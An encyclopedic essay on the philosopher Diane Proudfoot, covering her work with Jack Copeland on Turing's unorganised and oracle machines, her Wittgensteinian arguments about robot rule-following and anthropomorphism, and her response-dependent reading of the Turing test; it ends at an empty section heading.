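# Diane Proudfoot's career and her philosophy of artificial intelligence

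## Education, posts and the collaboration with Jack Copeland

Diane Proudfoot is a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in Christchurch, New Zealand. She writes on artificial intelligence (AI), the British mathematician Alan Turing (1912–1954) and the Austrian-born philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951), and much of her work combines at least two of these subjects. Her main contribution to the philosophy of AI is a new reading of the Turing test, Turing's proposal for judging whether a machine thinks. On her reading, the test depends on how people respond to the machine. She has also argued, drawing on Wittgenstein, that most future robots will not follow rules in the sense that language and reasoning require, and that people see minds in machines too readily. She wrote much of her historical work on Turing with Jack Copeland, a philosopher, logician and historian of computing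 at the same university.

### Education and posts

Proudfoot studied at the University of Edinburgh, Dartmouth College, the University of California at Berkeley, where she was a Fulbright-Hays Scholar, and Cambridge, where she was an Andrew Carnegie Scholar. She gives this list in her biography on the University of Queensland's page *Professor Diane Proudfoot*. The University of Canterbury's *2006 Calendar* lists two degrees for her, an MA from Edinburgh and an MLitt, a research degree by thesis, from Cambridge. It lists none from Dartmouth or Berkeley, so she probably studied at both without taking a degree.

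Online profiles give different ranks for her, mostly because some of them are old. In 2006 she was a senior lecturer in Canterbury's School of Philosophy and Religious Studies, which Copeland then headed. In 2016 she was an associate professor, the title the Center for Mind and Culture used when it publicised her short essay on what the philosophy of religion offers to the modern university. An undated page of the Israel Institute for Advanced Studies, where she was a fellow, lists her as Associate Professor/Reader and Head of Philosophy at Canterbury. She must have been head at some point between 2006 and 2022, because a Canterbury staff list that a blog reposted in April 2022 already has her as a full professor, co-ordinating honours and postgraduate study. A second Queensland profile is headed "Professor", but its text gives her title as associate professor.

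She has also held visiting posts or scholarships at Georgetown, New York University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the United States, and at the Federal Institute of Technology in Switzerland. She gave the Lovelace Lecture at a Canterbury conference on AI. It was about whether Turing endorsed the computational theory of mind, the view that thinking is a kind of computation.

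### The collaboration with Copeland

PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists 72 works under Proudfoot's name, a large share of them co-written with Copeland. Their joint work on Turing goes back at least to 1994, when the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* published their paper *Turing, Wittgenstein and the science of the mind*. Turing attended Wittgenstein's 1939 Cambridge lectures on the foundations of mathematics, and students' notes record long exchanges between them about whether a hidden contradiction in mathematics could do any harm. Copeland and Proudfoot's *What Turing did after he invented the universal Turing machine* (2000) examines how the two men's views connect on cognition, machine intelligence and the relation between truth and proof. It also traces the origins of AI to post-war Britain, whereas the usual account begins with a 1956 summer workshop at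 Dartmouth College in the United States.

Most philosophers who discuss Turing work from his 1936 paper, which introduced the Turing machine, and his 1950 paper, which introduced the Turing test. He also left reports, typescripts, letters and radio talks. In 2000 Copeland and Proudfoot founded the Turing Archive for the History of Computing, a website of digital facsimiles of original documents by Turing and other pioneers of computing. Proudfoot, its co-director, describes it as the largest such collection on the web, and it has won awards from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and *Scientific American*. The two also received a Marsden Grant, from the Royal Society of New Zealand's fund for basic research, to work on the philosophical foundations of cognitive science and computer science.

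Proudfoot's philosophy also draws on the lesser-known documents. Her reading of the Turing test depends on what Turing wrote and said about intelligence in 1948 and 1952, and the 1950 paper shows little sign of it.

Copeland and Proudfoot have also written several surveys that introduce students to the subject, including the chapter on AI in *The Oxford Handbook of Philosophy of Cognitive Science* (2012). Proudfoot wrote or co-wrote four consecutive chapters of *The Turing Guide* (2017), a large collection that Copeland edited with three others. She wrote three of them alone, on the Turing test, Turing's concept of intelligence and "child machines" (his idea of building a simple machine and educating it), and the other, on computing with neurons, with Copeland.

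### Unorganised machines

That last chapter takes up a claim the two first made twenty years earlier. Connectionism is the approach to AI that uses networks of simple units loosely resembling neurons, and today's large language models descend from it. Histories of the approach usually start with Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who published a mathematical model of networks of neurons in 1943, and then move to Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a trainable network of the late 1950s. In *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism* (1996), Copeland and Proudfoot placed Turing between them. They argued that he was probably the first to think of making a computer from a network of neuron-like units connected largely at random.

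Proudfoot and Copeland's evidence is "Intelligent Machinery", a report Turing wrote in 1948 for the National Physical Laboratory near London. It describes what he called unorganised machines. Each unit in such a machine has two inputs and one output, and every signal is a 0 or a 1. At each tick of a central clock, a unit outputs 0 if both its inputs were 1, and 1 otherwise. Engineers now call this a NAND gate, and any logic circuit can be built from NAND gates alone.

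In the simplest kind of unorganised machine the wiring is random and stays as it is. Turing's more interesting kind, the B-type, has a switch on every connection, which a trainer can set from outside. In one position the switch lets signals through. In the other it sends a constant 1 down the wire, whatever arrives. A NAND gate with a constant 1 on one input simply reverses whatever comes in on the other, so the second position in effect cuts the connection. Training consists in setting these switches until the network does what the trainer wants. Turing's phrase for it was "appropriate interference, mimicking education", and he held that with enough units a network could learn any task that a Turing machine can carry out. (A Turing machine is his abstract model of a computer, a device that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a fixed table of rules. Strictly speaking,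 a finite network can match only a machine whose tape is also finite.)

Copeland and Proudfoot make a narrow claim for Turing's priority, and it seems right. McCulloch and Pitts had networks of idealised neurons five years before Turing, but they were mainly interested in what a given network could compute. Turing added the idea of starting with a random network and organising it by training. He also proposed simulating both the network and its training on an ordinary digital computer, as nearly all such research does now. His report anticipated later work, but Rosenblatt could not have built on it because it stayed unpublished until 1968, fourteen years after Turing's death. Turing's switches were also either on or off, whereas training a modern network adjusts connection strengths in small steps. He had no general method for deciding which switch to set, and finding one was most of the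 work that remained.

Proudfoot and Copeland wrote the foreword to Christof Teuscher's *Turing's Connectionism* (2002), a study of these networks, and in 2023 they published a two-page correction to their 1996 article.

### Oracle machines

*Alan Turing's Forgotten Ideas in Computer Science*, published in *Scientific American* in 1999, is their best-known joint piece and the one that drew the most criticism. It presented two of Turing's neglected ideas, the unorganised machines and the oracle machine, to general readers.

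In 1936 Turing proved that no Turing machine can solve certain well-defined problems. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any given program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. In a 1939 paper on systems of logic, he imagined a machine that can consult an "oracle" at certain steps. The oracle returns the correct answer to a question that no Turing machine can settle. He called these machines o-machines and showed that they too cannot solve some problems.

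Copeland and Proudfoot treated the o-machine as the beginning of what Copeland named hypercomputation, computation beyond the reach of any Turing machine. They also considered what a physical oracle would have to be like. Suppose all programs are numbered, and let τ be the binary fraction 0.b₁b₂b₃…, where bₙ is 1 if program n halts and 0 if it does not. No Turing machine can generate the digits of τ. A device that held exactly τ units of some quantity, such as electric charge, and could measure it to any precision would solve the halting problem by reading off bₙ for program n.

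Martin Davis, an American logician and one of the founders of computability theory, attacked this line of thought in "The Myth of Hypercomputation" (2004). His central complaint was that the result is trivial, because anyone who feeds uncomputable data into a machine can get uncomputable data out. The power lies wholly in τ, and nobody has explained where τ would come from. It is also unclear how anyone could recognise a working oracle, since for any finite list of correct answers, some ordinary program produces the same list.

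The device also faces a physical limit. To read the hundredth digit of τ, it must measure its charge to about one part in 10³⁰. Charge comes in whole electrons, and one coulomb contains roughly 6 × 10¹⁸ of them, so a store of one coulomb could hold only about 62 digits.

Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, disputed the historical account. In a response on his website, he argued that Turing meant the oracle as a purely mathematical device and was not thinking of anyone building one. Turing's wording appears to support him, since Turing says almost nothing about the oracle's nature in the 1939 paper except that "it cannot be a machine".

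Copeland replies in *Narrow Versus Wide Mechanism* (2000) that "machine" in that sentence is short for "Turing machine". On this reading, the remark means only that no Turing machine can do the oracle's job, which is true by definition, and Turing goes straight on to describe the o-machine as a new kind of machine. The reply reflects a more general point that Copeland and Proudfoot have argued together. The Church–Turing thesis, which Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church put forward in 1936, concerns what a human clerk can work out with pencil and paper by following fixed instructions. In its original form it does not limit what any mechanism could do, though many later writers have read it that way.

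The general point is sound, because no theorem of 1936 shows that nature contains no uncomputable process. Copeland's reading of the disputed sentence is also reasonable. But it doesn't follow that Turing saw the o-machine as something to look for in the physical world, and the 1939 paper contains no hint of how to make one. Davis has a much stronger argument about the prospects for real hardware.

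In a later joint paper, *Deviant encodings and Turing's analysis of computability* (2010), Copeland and Proudfoot defended Turing against the charge that his account of computability is circular. A Turing machine handles strings of marks, not numbers, so somebody has to choose which string stands for which number, and a perverse choice can build the answers into the notation. If the numeral for n begins with a 1 when program n halts and with a 0 when it doesn't, a trivial machine can "solve" the halting problem by reading the first mark. The obvious remedy is to allow only computable notations, but then the analysis seems to rely on the idea it sets out to explain. The trick with the numerals resembles the one that Davis found in the oracle, because in both cases the uncomputable information is already in the input.

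### Work outside AI

Proudfoot has also published on other subjects. In *Possible Worlds Semantics and Fiction* (2006) she raised new problems for David Lewis's theory of truth in fiction. Lewis held, roughly, that a claim is true in a story if it holds in the possible worlds most like ours where someone tells the story as known fact. In *Sylvan's Bottle and other Problems* (2018) she argued more generally that every proposed logic of fiction fails for some actual or imaginable story. She has written on the philosophy of religion, including an essay on two lectures that Karl Popper gave on the subject. Her article with Emma Maurice, *Anscombe, Practice, and Indigenous Agency* (2025), concerns intention in letters from 1850 to 1950 by members of Ngāi Tahu, the principal Māori tribe of New Zealand's South Island. The title refers to Elizabeth Anscombe, Wittgenstein's student, who wrote *Intention*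 (1957).

### The imitation game

Proudfoot's later arguments about machines depend on the details of the imitation game, the basis of Turing's test, which he described in three versions. "Intelligent Machinery" (1948) describes a chess version. A poor player exchanges moves with an opponent in another room and has to tell whether the opponent is a second poor player or a person working through a chess program by hand. Turing reported that he had tried something like it. "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950) contains the famous version. It starts from a party game in which an interrogator puts typed questions to a hidden man and woman and tries to work out which is the woman, while the man tries to mislead. A computer then takes the man's place. In the form that most people now have in mind, the interrogator must say which of two hidden players is the computer. Turing predicted that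 in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questions. He gave the third version in a BBC radio discussion in January 1952. A jury, whose members should not be experts on machines, questions one hidden player at a time, sometimes a machine and sometimes a man, and the machine has to fool a considerable proportion of them. Asked how long it would be before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred, Turing said at least a hundred years.

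## Wittgenstein, rule-following and seeing minds in machines

For Wittgenstein, speaking a language takes more than producing the right words at the right moments, which is what a machine that did well in the imitation game would do. Proudfoot's most sceptical work on AI starts from this view. In *The implications of an externalist theory of rule-following behavior for robot cognition*, a 2004 article in *Minds and Machines*, she concludes that most, and perhaps all, future computers and robots will not use language, possess concepts or reason.

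The abstract on PhilArchive gives three premises. The first is Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and behaving in accordance with one. Proudfoot reads this distinction in an "externalist" way, on which the difference lies in history and social practice, outside the individual's head. The second is that psychological capacities appear to depend on rule-following. The third concerns "pragmatic issues about training", presumably that hardly anyone will have reason to give a machine the upbringing that rule-following requires.

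### A child and a program

Suppose a child and a short computer program both write 2, 4, 6, 8. Both conform to the rule "add 2", but also to endlessly many other rules. One is the formula 2n + (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4), which gives 2, 4, 6, 8 as n runs from 1 to 4, and then 34. Roderick Long points out in *Wittgenstein on Rule-Following* that any actual stretch of behaviour is finite, so it can continue in infinitely many ways.

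Looking inside the child or the program doesn't settle which rule is being followed. Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to add 2 but who, on reaching 1000, writes 1004, 1008, and sincerely believes that this is going on in the same way. Any formula in the pupil's mind could be interpreted in the same odd way. The program's code contains an instruction to double n, but this doesn't settle the question either. Saul Kripke, whose 1982 book on Wittgenstein set off much of the modern debate, observed that real machines are finite and break down. If the program prints 11 after 8, the circuits alone do not determine whether it has doubled wrongly or computed some peculiar function correctly. We call it a mistake because the programmer wanted doubling.

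On the externalist account, the child follows the rule because a teacher gave examples and corrected errors, the child learned to accept the corrections, and both belong to a community with a settled custom of counting. The program has no such background. Its standard of correctness belongs to its programmer and users, so it behaves in accordance with "add 2" without following it. *The Rule-Following Problem Problem and Its Solution* also reads Wittgenstein as treating rule-following as a public process to which the contents of a person's consciousness are irrelevant.

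Philosophers disagree about how much history matters to whether someone is calculating or means anything. Wittgenstein imagines God creating, for two minutes only, a replica of part of England in which someone makes exactly the pencil marks of a mathematician at work. He doubts that we have to call this calculating. Donald Davidson, an American philosopher, reached a similar conclusion about "Swampman", a perfect double of himself that lightning makes from a dead tree. He argued that the double means nothing by its sounds because it has no history of learning words. Many philosophers find that hard to believe, since Swampman would pass any examination that Davidson could. According to PhilArchive, Proudfoot's paper cites Davidson and, among the critics, Robert Kirk's *The Trouble with Ultra-Externalism* (1994).

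A weaker externalism is easier to defend. Tyler Burge, whom Proudfoot also cites, described a man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. His belief is false because his community uses "arthritis" only for a disease of the joints. In a community that used the word more widely, the same man with the same brain would have had a different, true belief. Burge's case shows that surroundings help to determine which concept someone has, but Proudfoot needs the stronger claim that without the right surroundings there is no concept at all.

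The history also might not have to be social. Ruth Millikan, another philosopher on Proudfoot's list, discusses male hoverflies, which intercept passing females by turning through a particular angle. Millikan holds that the fly follows a rule, because its ancestors reproduced by turning that way, and that a fly that turns differently makes an error. If she is right, natural selection can set a standard of correctness without teachers or customs.

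The link from rules to minds has some support. Words have correct and incorrect uses, and reasoning differs from a mere train of thoughts because some steps are valid and others are not. A desire also has a standard of success. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality*, smoking one brand of cigar does not satisfy a desire to smoke a different brand. But a thought can have a standard of success without the thinker following a rule, and some interpreters believe the later Wittgenstein saw only an analogy between speaking and rule-following. Proudfoot calls the connections "prima facie".

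Because the argument depends on training, its conclusion is a prediction. The argument allows for a machine with the right upbringing, though in 2004 it was reasonable to doubt that many people would take the trouble to provide one. Turing had planned such an upbringing for his child machines. In *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022), Proudfoot describes how he wanted the teacher to welcome the machine's surprises, as one does when a pupil goes beyond the lesson.

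### Training on human text

This forecast has held up worst, because every large language model has a long history of training. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of human writing. Then people, or other models used in their place, rate its answers, and further training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely.

Training arguably supplies much of the missing background. The training text records the customs in which words have their correct uses, and many of the ratings used in training come from people who take part in those customs. Philip Pettit's genealogy of rule-following explains how creatures like us could have come to follow rules as a by-product of becoming sensitive to classes of things, acting jointly, and teaching and learning from one another. Training makes a model sensitive to classes of things and gives it something like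 learning from others. It is less clear whether models act jointly, though a programmer and a model working on the same code come close. Millikan's view is even more favourable to models. Training keeps the settings that reduce error, roughly as natural selection keeps useful traits, so a trained model has a history that makes some of its outputs mistakes.

One objection, which I do not think is decisive, is that adjusting numbers to reduce an error score is not teaching. A child who writes 1004 after 1000 can come to see that this was wrong and later correct someone else. A model in conversation also accepts and offers corrections, but someone who doubts that it follows rules will see only more behaviour that fits them. Wittgenstein's own child, however, also begins with drill, and reacts to encouragement and correction long before it can give reasons.

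A harder question is whether copies of a trained model share its history, since a company trains a model once and then runs thousands of copies. If the history belongs to the trained network, every copy inherits it. If each individual needs its own history, no copy has one, and neither would a perfect copy of an educated adult. An externalist has to choose between these views, and the 2004 premises do not settle which is right. Those premises no longer yield the conclusion unless something shows that this kind of training is the wrong kind.

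Language models now converse fluently and have proved theorems that had been open. A proof that passes a computer check is correct whatever produced it, and a new proof cannot be a memorised answer. These results show that a machine can conform to the rules of inference through long and unfamiliar arguments. They do not refute Proudfoot's argument, because its externalist premise requires a reasoner to have a certain kind of past, and no proof can show that its producer has one. But the argument gave no reason to expect machines to fail at conversation or mathematics, and anyone who took "will not reason" as a prediction about performance would have been badly wrong.

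The remaining claim is about how to describe the performance, and it has become harder to defend. It is easy to deny that a system reasons when it does little. But when it finds a proof that mathematicians had failed to find, many people will give up the link between reasoning and rule-following, at least in Wittgenstein's demanding sense, rather than deny that the system reasoned.

### Pianolas and smiling robots

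The American philosopher John Searle also argued that machines can produce the right words without understanding them. In his 1980 Chinese Room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with an English rule book. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the book to assemble replies that fluent speakers find perfectly good. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he doesn't understand the replies. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

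Proudfoot's *Wittgenstein's Anticipation of the Chinese Room* (2002) presents Wittgenstein as a forerunner of Searle's argument. In lectures in 1933–34, before Turing had described his computing machines, Wittgenstein talked about "reading-machines" that turn signs into sounds without understanding them. According to *Wittgenstein and Turing on AI* (2024), his usual example was the pianola, which plays whatever pattern of holes is in the roll and is general-purpose in the sense that it can play any tune in the right format. Wittgenstein also remarked that someone could make "Chinese noises" without speaking Chinese.

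Searle thinks the missing element is conscious mental life, which humans have because of their biology. But Wittgenstein dismissed such inner states as "gaseous" and looked to behaviour, history and environment. He therefore anticipated Searle's example much more than Searle's explanation of it.

Proudfoot (2013), in *Can a Robot Smile?*, applies Wittgenstein's approach to Kismet, a robot head that Cynthia Breazeal built at MIT to learn from people through facial expressions, as infants do. Breazeal usually put Kismet's "emotions" in quotation marks, but used none when she wrote that it smiled and frowned. Proudfoot separates two senses of "smile". In the anatomical sense, a smile is a certain arrangement of features, which even an emoticon has. In the embedded sense, the arrangement must also have the meaning of a smile, which depends on its place in human life.

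An embedded smile must belong to a varied and mobile play of expressions. Wittgenstein asked whether a face that snapped between five fixed positions could really smile. The smile must also occur among the activities that make a smile friendly, kindly or malicious. Kismet's smile has none of these qualities, because the robot does nothing else that friendliness or malice involves. Proudfoot calls this the embedding problem, which better motors would not solve.

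Babies are a difficulty for this account because they too have little of the surrounding behaviour at about two months, when psychologists usually date the start of social smiling. Proudfoot replies that a baby's expressions vary more than Kismet's and occur in many more contexts. Wittgenstein also allowed that a child who reaches for something with a cry expresses a desire, so a baby's smile could express pleasure in a similarly primitive way. That seems right, but it makes embedding a matter of degree. A robot with a richer life could then gradually come to smile too, so the argument is stronger against Kismet than against robots in general.

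This also helps to explain why Proudfoot does not count Wittgenstein among the opponents of AI. In *Wittgenstein and Turing on AI* she rejects two common accounts. Most philosophers class both men as behaviourists, while Wittgenstein's sympathisers more often present him as a fierce critic of Turing who thought it was nonsense to ask whether machines can think. Her earlier papers contain reasons against both views. If the same movements can be a smile in one setting and a grimace in another, the movements alone cannot determine what someone is expressing. And if a machine lacks only the right history and surroundings, it makes sense to ask whether it thinks. Wittgenstein did write that we say only of a human being and what is like one that it thinks, but "what is like one" could include a machine.

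### The forensic problem of anthropomorphism

One visitor put his face very close to the robot Kismet's. When it drew back, looking and sounding annoyed, he rolled his chair about three feet away and apologised. Experts can also respond to machines as if they had minds. In *Anthropomorphism* (2015), Zlotowski, Proudfoot and colleagues mention a researcher who called his robot vacuum cleaner "friendly", and a team who wrote that their creature made of Lego bricks "does nothing but think". When Turing played chess against a person working through a program on paper, he had "a definite feeling that one is pitting one's wits against something alive".

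In *Anthropomorphism and AI* (2011), Proudfoot describes what she calls the forensic problem of anthropomorphism. If researchers slip into make-believe about a machine they build, their judgement that it is intelligent is poor evidence. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott recommended colourless technical language as a remedy. Proudfoot thinks this does not go far enough, because people who carefully avoid saying that a robot is happy still say that it smiles.

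She finds a better remedy in the design of the imitation game, which has three safeguards:

1. With both players hidden and replying in text, neither a face nor a voice can prompt a sympathetic response.
2. Taking a computer for a person is embarrassing, so the interrogator has a reason to resist the impression of a mind.
3. Any tendency to see minds that remains applies to both conversations, so it should not favour the machine over the human.

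Some evidence suggests that the fear of embarrassment makes judges cautious. In early contests for the Loebner Prize, an annual competition based on Turing's test, judges interviewed the contestants one at a time and were so wary of being fooled that they mistook some of the humans for computers. One was a woman at the first contest, in 1991, who knew a great deal about Shakespeare. Those contests did not test the last step, though, because nobody compared two contestants side by side.

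That step depends on an assumption about how the bias operates. Suppose an interrogator rates how human each player seems out of 10, and without any bias would give the human 8 and the machine 4. If the tendency to see minds adds 2 points to each, the scores become 10 and 6, and the gap is unchanged. If it adds 6, both players reach the maximum of 10 and the interrogator can only guess. The bias applies equally to both players in each case, but in the second it removes the machine's disadvantage, because a strong tendency to fill in whatever a speaker lacks helps the speaker who lacks more.

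General suspicion does not help here either. A wary judge who interviews each player separately can call them all machines. But when the interrogator must decide which of two hidden players is the computer, the computer passes if the interrogator picks the human.

Philip Ball, in *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?*, reports that almost all the speakers at a Royal Society meeting for the 75th anniversary of Turing's 1950 paper dismissed the test, because people project minds onto mindless things with very little prompting. This is too quick as an objection to Proudfoot, since the game's safeguards reduce the problem, though they don't remove it. Warwick and Shah, who ran imitation games at the Royal Society, focused mainly on the judges' fallibility. A simple check would be to also enter an obviously weak program. If interrogators reliably identify it as a machine but fail to identify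 a better one, projection alone cannot explain the better program's success.

The remedy is also in tension with the 2004 argument. The game can protect a judgement from make-believe, but it cannot reveal a machine's past, so a machine could win a perfectly run game and still lack the history that rule-following requires.

### The case for and against humanlike robots

The safeguards are hard to apply to robots with faces. Zlotowski and colleagues consider an open game, in which the interrogator sees both a lifelike robot and a person. The interrogator would probably study the skin and facial muscles, which have nothing to do with intelligence. Hiding both players avoids this, but then the engineering of the face does not affect the result. They conclude that the standard game would suffice as a test but does not suit the trend towards increasingly realistic robots.

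Their review, which combines philosophy, social psychology and experiments on human–robot interaction, still finds several advantages in a humanlike design. Untrained people can understand and predict such a robot more easily, and they interact with it more, which gives a learning robot more practice. They also treat it less harshly than a machine-like one. Psychologists can use it to test theories of child development under controlled conditions.

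The drawbacks of making a robot look human depend on the robot's job. Patients felt less embarrassed when a machine-like robot gave them a medical check-up, and people in a search-and-rescue setting were calmer with a robot that did not look human. A human form also raises expectations that the robot may not meet. For AI as a field, the paper ranks the forensic problem as the most serious risk, above the danger that the public will overestimate progress and the complaint that human intelligence is the wrong target.

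*More Human Than Human* (Zlotowski, Proudfoot and Bartneck, 2013) questions the "uncanny valley", the roboticist Masahiro Mori's 1970 hypothesis that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, until a nearly human one suddenly repels them. The paper criticises researchers for fitting data to Mori's graph, often using still pictures instead of real encounters. No one had yet shown that robots become likeable again on the far side of the valley, while still distinguishable from people.

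The 2015 paper also examines what people mean when they tick a box saying that a robot looks happy. We say that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and leave out "in the story". In the same way, "the robot is happy" may be short for "the robot would be happy if it were human". Someone who means only this is not attributing feelings to the robot, but many published experiments cannot distinguish this meaning from the literal one. The paper proposes finer-grained experiments to find out which one people mean.

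## Turing's test as a test of how people respond

Proudfoot argues that the Turing test examines the person talking to the machine, whereas most philosophers who discuss the test assume that it examines the machine. On her reading, Turing held that this person's response helps to settle whether the machine thinks. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* (2005) sketched the idea as a form of externalism, on which intelligence depends partly on the machine's social surroundings. She credits Copeland with noticing that Turing's 1948 remarks on the nature of intelligence come directly before his first description of the imitation game. *Rethinking Turing's Test* (2013), in the *Journal of Philosophy*, uses a more exact notion, response-dependence, which she developed in several later papers. These papers are mainly about what Turing believed, and it is less clear whether she believes it too.

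### Against the behaviourist reading

On the behaviourist reading, a machine that behaves like a thinker is a thinker. Wolfe Mays, a colleague of Turing's at Manchester, read the test this way when he criticised it in 1952, and Hodges's biography still calls it an "operational definition" of thinking. *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications* (Proudfoot 2020) gives three arguments against this reading.

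One argument against a behaviourist reading of the test is that the result of the imitation game is a fact about the interrogator. Turing asks whether the interrogator will decide wrongly as often as in the party game with a man and a woman. Fooling the interrogator is poor evidence of humanlike behaviour, even if a behaviourist counts it as an indirect sign, because the interrogator may be gullible or the programmer lucky. The game's design is also odd for a test of behaviour, which could simply set the machine some tasks, without a second player or any deception. Finally, Turing's own words conflict with behaviourism. He wrote in 1948 that how far we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing's properties. Behaviour is one of those properties, so it cannot be enough on its own.

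The argument from the game's design is weaker than it looks, because a behaviourist could have designed the same game. Ordinary conversation has no marking scheme, since a good answer to a question about a poem or a bad day can take countless forms. Asking a person to tell the machine from a human is therefore a natural way to measure how alike the two are, and the human player provides a comparison.

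Proudfoot's case therefore rests mainly on the 1948 remark, which is about when we *regard* something as intelligent. Turing adds that when we can predict a thing's behaviour we have "little temptation to imagine intelligence", and the words "temptation" and "imagine" can suggest a mistake. Proudfoot answers in *An Analysis of Turing’s Criterion for ‘Thinking’* that the machine does well in the game precisely when the interrogator imagines intelligence in it, so Turing can hardly have considered this response a mere error. Her answer is reasonable, but it relies on her view of the game's purpose.

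### Against the inductive reading

James Moor, an American philosopher, proposed in 1976 that success in the game is good evidence of thinking, much as other people's conversation is evidence that they think. On his account, thinking is inner information processing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* similarly holds that a machine's ability to converse with us is good grounds for supposing it intelligent. An advantage of this reading is that later evidence can overturn an early success.

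Proudfoot's evidence against Moor comes mostly from the 1952 radio discussion. Turing's colleague Max Newman understood the test to mean that nobody may "go behind the scenes and criticise the method", and Turing did not object. If the game were a way of finding out about inner processes, there would be no reason to forbid looking at them directly. However, Newman's remark fits a behaviourist reading of the test as well as it fits Proudfoot's. Turing also said that once we see cause and effect at work in the brain, we regard it as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work". He expected the discovery of the mechanism to destroy the impression of thought, whereas on Moor's account finding the right mechanism should confirm that a machine thinks. This is a good reason to doubt that Turing held Moor's view.

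### Turing's criterion

A concept is response-dependent if it applies to a thing partly because of how suitable observers respond to it in suitable conditions. The usual example is colour. On a response-dependence account, a tomato is red if and only if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions. It is still red at night, and still red if a colour-blind person sees it as brown, because darkness is not a normal condition and colour-blindness is not normal vision. The light the tomato reflects explains why it looks red, but does not by itself make it red. Proudfoot takes Turing's phrase "emotional concept" to mean a response-dependent concept.

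Replacing "red" with "intelligent" gives a first version: a thing is intelligent if and only if it appears intelligent to normal observers in normal conditions. This is not very informative until someone specifies the observers and the conditions. Proudfoot finds both in Turing's descriptions of the game and makes four changes.

"If and only if" becomes "if" because Turing accepted that an intelligent machine might fail his test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a machine that refuses, on moral grounds, to pretend to be human.

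The normal conditions become an unrestricted imitation game, with questions on almost any subject, which rules out the chess version.

In Turing's test, the normal observer is an average interrogator, someone who is not an expert on machines. According to Turing, a person who works out the rules of a machine's behaviour will no longer find it intelligent.

The last change adds the words "in the actual world". Turing's criterion is then that a computer thinks if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted imitation game.

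In this test, a machine "appears intelligent" if interrogators take it for the human often enough, however the game is scored. If an interrogator correctly identifies the machine, the machine fails with that interrogator, even if the interrogator thinks it brilliant. The game therefore measures whether a machine seems human, and under the criterion, seeming human counts as a way of seeming intelligent.

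### The giant lookup table

The words "in the actual world" deal with the best-known objection to the test, which the American philosopher Ned Block published in 1981. Block described a machine with a table of every sensible conversation up to a certain length. The machine finds the conversation so far in the table and prints the next line. It would converse perfectly without working anything out, and most people conclude that it would not think.

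No such machine could exist. English text carries roughly one bit of information per character, so there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, plausible exchanges of a thousand characters, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block concedes that his machine is only logically possible. Newman made a related point in 1952, when he told Turing that it would take an hour or so to program the Manchester computer to find the best chess move by analysing every possible game, but the program would run for "thousands of millions of years". Turing agreed that time was the real technical difficulty.

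The clause keeps the table from being a counterexample, but it does not explain why the table would not think. People who find Block's example convincing believe that what happens inside a machine matters. If appearing intelligent in the game is enough, it is hard to see why a table that passed would be less intelligent than any other machine that passed. Proudfoot can correctly reply that Turing wanted a criterion for machines that someone might build, but this does not explain the intuition about the table.

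### One game and three readings

Suppose a schoolteacher questions two hidden players for an hour about gardening, a recent film and how to console a friend who has failed an exam, and then picks the machine as the human. If other average interrogators also pick the machine often enough, it does well in the test.

A behaviourist concludes that the machine thinks because it conversed as a thinker does, and that the teacher's mistake only helped to reveal this. Moor concludes that the machine probably thinks, but would change his mind if engineers opened it and found nothing like the processing he expected. On Proudfoot's reading of Turing, the machine thinks, and the responses of the teacher and the other interrogators are part of what makes this true.

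Suppose an AI engineer reads the same conversations, recognises the method behind the answers and sees only a mechanism. A behaviourist's verdict would stay the same, because the machine's behaviour has not changed. Moor might reasonably prefer the engineer's evidence to the teacher's impression. On Proudfoot's reading, Turing would disregard the engineer's judgement, because the engineer knows too much about machines to be an average interrogator.

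### Free will and surprise

Proudfoot finds the same pattern in Turing's remarks on free will. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". Turing restated this as the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise, and replied that machines often surprised him. He admitted that some did so only because he had calculated carelessly. The surprises of a learning machine, whose teacher knows little about what is going on inside it, were more important. If a machine did something interesting that nobody had anticipated, Turing was inclined to say that it "had originated something".

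In *Turing and Free Will* (2017), Proudfoot derives a second criterion from these remarks, that a computer acts freely if, in the actual world, average educators who are teaching it to generalise from experience see it as the ultimate origin of its actions. She calls this response-dependence compatibilism. Compatibilists hold that an action can be free even if earlier causes determined it, and they usually locate this freedom in some feature of the agent, such as the ability to reflect on one's own desires. Proudfoot locates it partly in the teacher's response. On her view, a determined action can be free much as a tomato can be red although its particles have no colour.

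Copeland disagrees, taking Turing to mean that a deterministic machine could give a convincing imitation of a brain with free will. Others, including Hodges and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, connect Turing's view with physics. As a schoolboy Turing repeatedly borrowed a book in which the astronomer Arthur Eddington argued that quantum physics had removed the scientific objection to free will. But in 1950 Turing declined to say that a computer with a random element had free will, and a year later he said that a machine whose behaviour merely looked random would do just as well.

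Those remarks count against the appeal to physics but give less support to Proudfoot's alternative. In 1951 Turing also said that our feeling of free will might be an illusion, or that we might really be free although nothing in our behaviour showed it. Neither possibility fits easily with the idea that a thing is free if it appears so to suitable observers. Proudfoot suggests that Turing could have dismissed hidden freedom as he dismissed doubts about whether other people think, but he did not say this. Her account of free will ingeniously extends what he said about intelligence, but it has less support in his texts.

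### The computational theory of mind

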